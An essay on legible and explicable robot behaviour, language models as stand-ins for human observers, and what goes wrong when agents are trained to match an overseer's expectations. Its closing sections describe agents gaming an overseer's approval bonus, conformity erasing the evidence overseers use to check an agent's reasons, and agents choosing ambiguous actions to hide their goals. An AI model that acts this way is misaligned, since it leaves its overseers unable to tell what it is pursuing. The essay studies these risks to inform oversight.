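People near a robot often have to react before they could hear an explanation in words. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an arm that is helping someone with a cup but doesn't show whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. A mobile robot in a corridor may give no sign of whether it will let someone pass. Both robots could be doing their tasks correctly. The paper recommends that robots make their behaviour understandable mainly through how they move, and that a robot become more predictable when it is unsure, with simple fallback behaviour that people will recognise.

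Some experiments support this. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work alongside a robot and found that legible motion made the collaboration more fluent. According to Persiani and Hellström, people in that study also felt a greater sense of collaboration and preferred legible motion to the most efficient kind. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer or more comfortable, increased their trust, or led them to give the robot more informative feedback.

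Legibility also has an advantage over explicability if projection is a concern, because a planner that optimises for legibility scores well only when the observer correctly infers the robot's goal. A planner can score well on explicability as long as its behaviour doesn't surprise the observer, even if the observer is wrong about everything else.

That advantage depends on somebody knowing the agent's real goal. The builder of a robot with a planning file can look up the goal there, but the builder of a trained policy knows only the goal that training was supposed to instil. Delfosse and colleagues' agents for the game Kangaroo, for example, were supposed to rescue a joey but mostly punched monkeys. Rewarding such an agent for looking as though it was heading for the joey could make its behaviour more misleading.

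### Another meaning of legibility

In research on language models, "legibility" can also mean how easily a weaker checker can follow a written solution. A strong model writes an answer to a maths problem, for example, and a smaller model or a person with limited time tries to tell whether it is right. Training then rewards the strong model for solutions that are correct and that the checker accepts.

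Either property can occur without the other. A robot that heads straight for the wrong shelf is legible in Dragan and colleagues' sense, because anyone can see where it is going. A proof can be easy to check without revealing how the model found it or what the model would do with the next problem. Good results from training models to write checkable solutions are therefore no evidence that an overseer can tell what a scheduling program or a Pong agent is responding to.

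### Language models as stand-ins for human observers

To plan explicable or legible behaviour, an agent needs a model of its observer. Asking people about every candidate plan would take too long, but a language model might answer in their place. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this idea on GPT-4 as it was in September 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

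They wrote 20 situations covering five kinds of task and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and goal-hiding. In one situation, the Fetch robot has to take a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and takes one step to the left. The question is whether an observer would find this legible.

On these plain prompts, GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people who answered the same questions. They were further from the researchers' answer key, as one would want from a stand-in for people. The people often disagreed with the key. On questions about explicability, they matched it only 30% to 60% of the time, and least often for the Fetch. Even experts evidently find it hard to guess what other people will find explicable.

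Verma and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot. This made "can't say" the right answer to every question, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. In a separate test, 20 people watched a video in which the Fetch was blurred beyond recognition, and 75% of them answered correctly. A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it couldn't see the robot acting but still got the question about legibility wrong.

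The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the people had one situation with a visibly blurred robot and GPT-4 had 20 situations with an extra sentence in each. The other 25% of the people answered "no", which is also a reasonable answer when nobody can see the robot. But GPT-4's one out of 20 is still a very poor result. GPT-4 also did worse when the researchers mentioned that the robot had a label reading "Not a Legible Agent", which the observer couldn't read.

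Newer models do far better on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the available results are for general stories, not Verma and colleagues' robots. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All were nearly perfect on the classic tests, such as predicting where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out. Because the models could have memorized those tests, the researchers also wrote altered versions with different answers. Claude scored 10 out of 14 on these when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it didn't.

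There were two alterations that no model solved, both of which depended on what a character could plainly see. In one, a person leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes out, and someone else moves it to the top of a suitcase. The first person comes back and can see it there. Claude identified this as a classic test of false belief and answered that the person would look on the chest. In the other, the object was in a transparent container, and only GPT-5 got partial credit.

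*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a much larger test of 22 models on 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall, but on questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models included some old and small ones, and all of them had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the best current models would probably do better if they could reason first.

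This weakness matters for legibility, which depends on what the observer can see. If a shelf hides the warehouse robot's first two moves, the observer can't use them to infer where it is going. A builder can use ordinary geometry instead of the language model to work out which moves are visible from where the observer is standing, then give the overseer only those moves and let it judge for itself where the robot is going.

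*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another gap, between predicting what someone will think or do and acting sensibly on the prediction. GPT-4, for example, could describe how two players should take turns in a simple game but didn't take turns when it played. This gap matters less for an overseer that stands in for an observer, because the overseer only has to make the prediction and the planner chooses the action.

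The doorway problem remains however well the model reasons about beliefs. An overseer whose model of the task includes the doorway will report that the robot's first move is ambiguous, and the robot may then take a longer route to reassure an observer who was never confused. Before relying on the overseer as a stand-in, a builder should compare its answers with those of some real listeners, preferably in situations where its model of the task is known to differ from theirs.

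### When the overseer's expectations become the target

One could easily go further and train the agent on the overseer's judgments, for example by giving it a bonus for every move the overseer rates as reasonable. The agent would then conform to M_O, whether or not any person shared it.

The most obvious harm is the extra cost, which nearly tripled under full conformity in Chakraborti and colleagues' study. They also describe a Mars rover whose upgraded storage lets it carry all its samples at once. An observer who knows only the old rover expects it to collect, report and discard samples before it takes a picture. To meet that expectation, the rover has to perform six actions instead of one and gets no benefit from the upgrade.

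Training a specialist agent to conform to its overseer's expectations can also remove the behaviour that made it useful. An overseer with a grandmaster's habits would have scored AlphaZero's odd but strong bishop move poorly, and an agent trained on those scores would have learned to play the natural move.

The third harm is harder to notice. Normally, when an agent keeps doing what the overseer expects, this is some evidence that the overseer understands it. Say that an agent with the reasons the overseer imagines would match its expectations 95% of the time, and an agent with different reasons would match them 60% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) Ten matches in a row are then about 99 times as likely if the overseer is right about the reasons:

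0.95¹⁰ / 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 99

If training makes both kinds of agent match 95% of the time, the ratio is 1, and ten matches give no evidence about the agent's reasons. The overseer's explanations will sound just as plausible as before, and its predictions will be more accurate.

Training the agent with a bonus for agreement also removes the best test cases, the disputed states that would expose projection, but only in the situations that training covers. The Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle already makes the moves that the overseer expects in ordinary games, so it would collect the bonus without changing and still fail when the opponent froze. Explainers that learn from a judge's approval have much the same problem, except that here the agent learns to satisfy the judge.

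Sreedharan and colleagues point out the more worrying possibility that an agent can use a model of its observer to hide its goal rather than reveal it, by choosing actions that fit several goals equally well. A bonus for looking reasonable doesn't distinguish an agent that has the expected goal from one that only appears to.

Explicable or legible behaviour is still worthwhile when the agent gives up little for it, as with the warehouse robot, which loses nothing by turning right first. A builder can keep most of this benefit by limiting how much the agent may give up, for instance by letting it choose the most legible plan among those at most 5% worse than the best. If the agent is a trained policy, the builder should also keep the version from before the bonus and run both in the same situations. Wherever the two act differently, the agent is acting as it does because the overseer expects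 it to, and an honest explanation has to include that reason.
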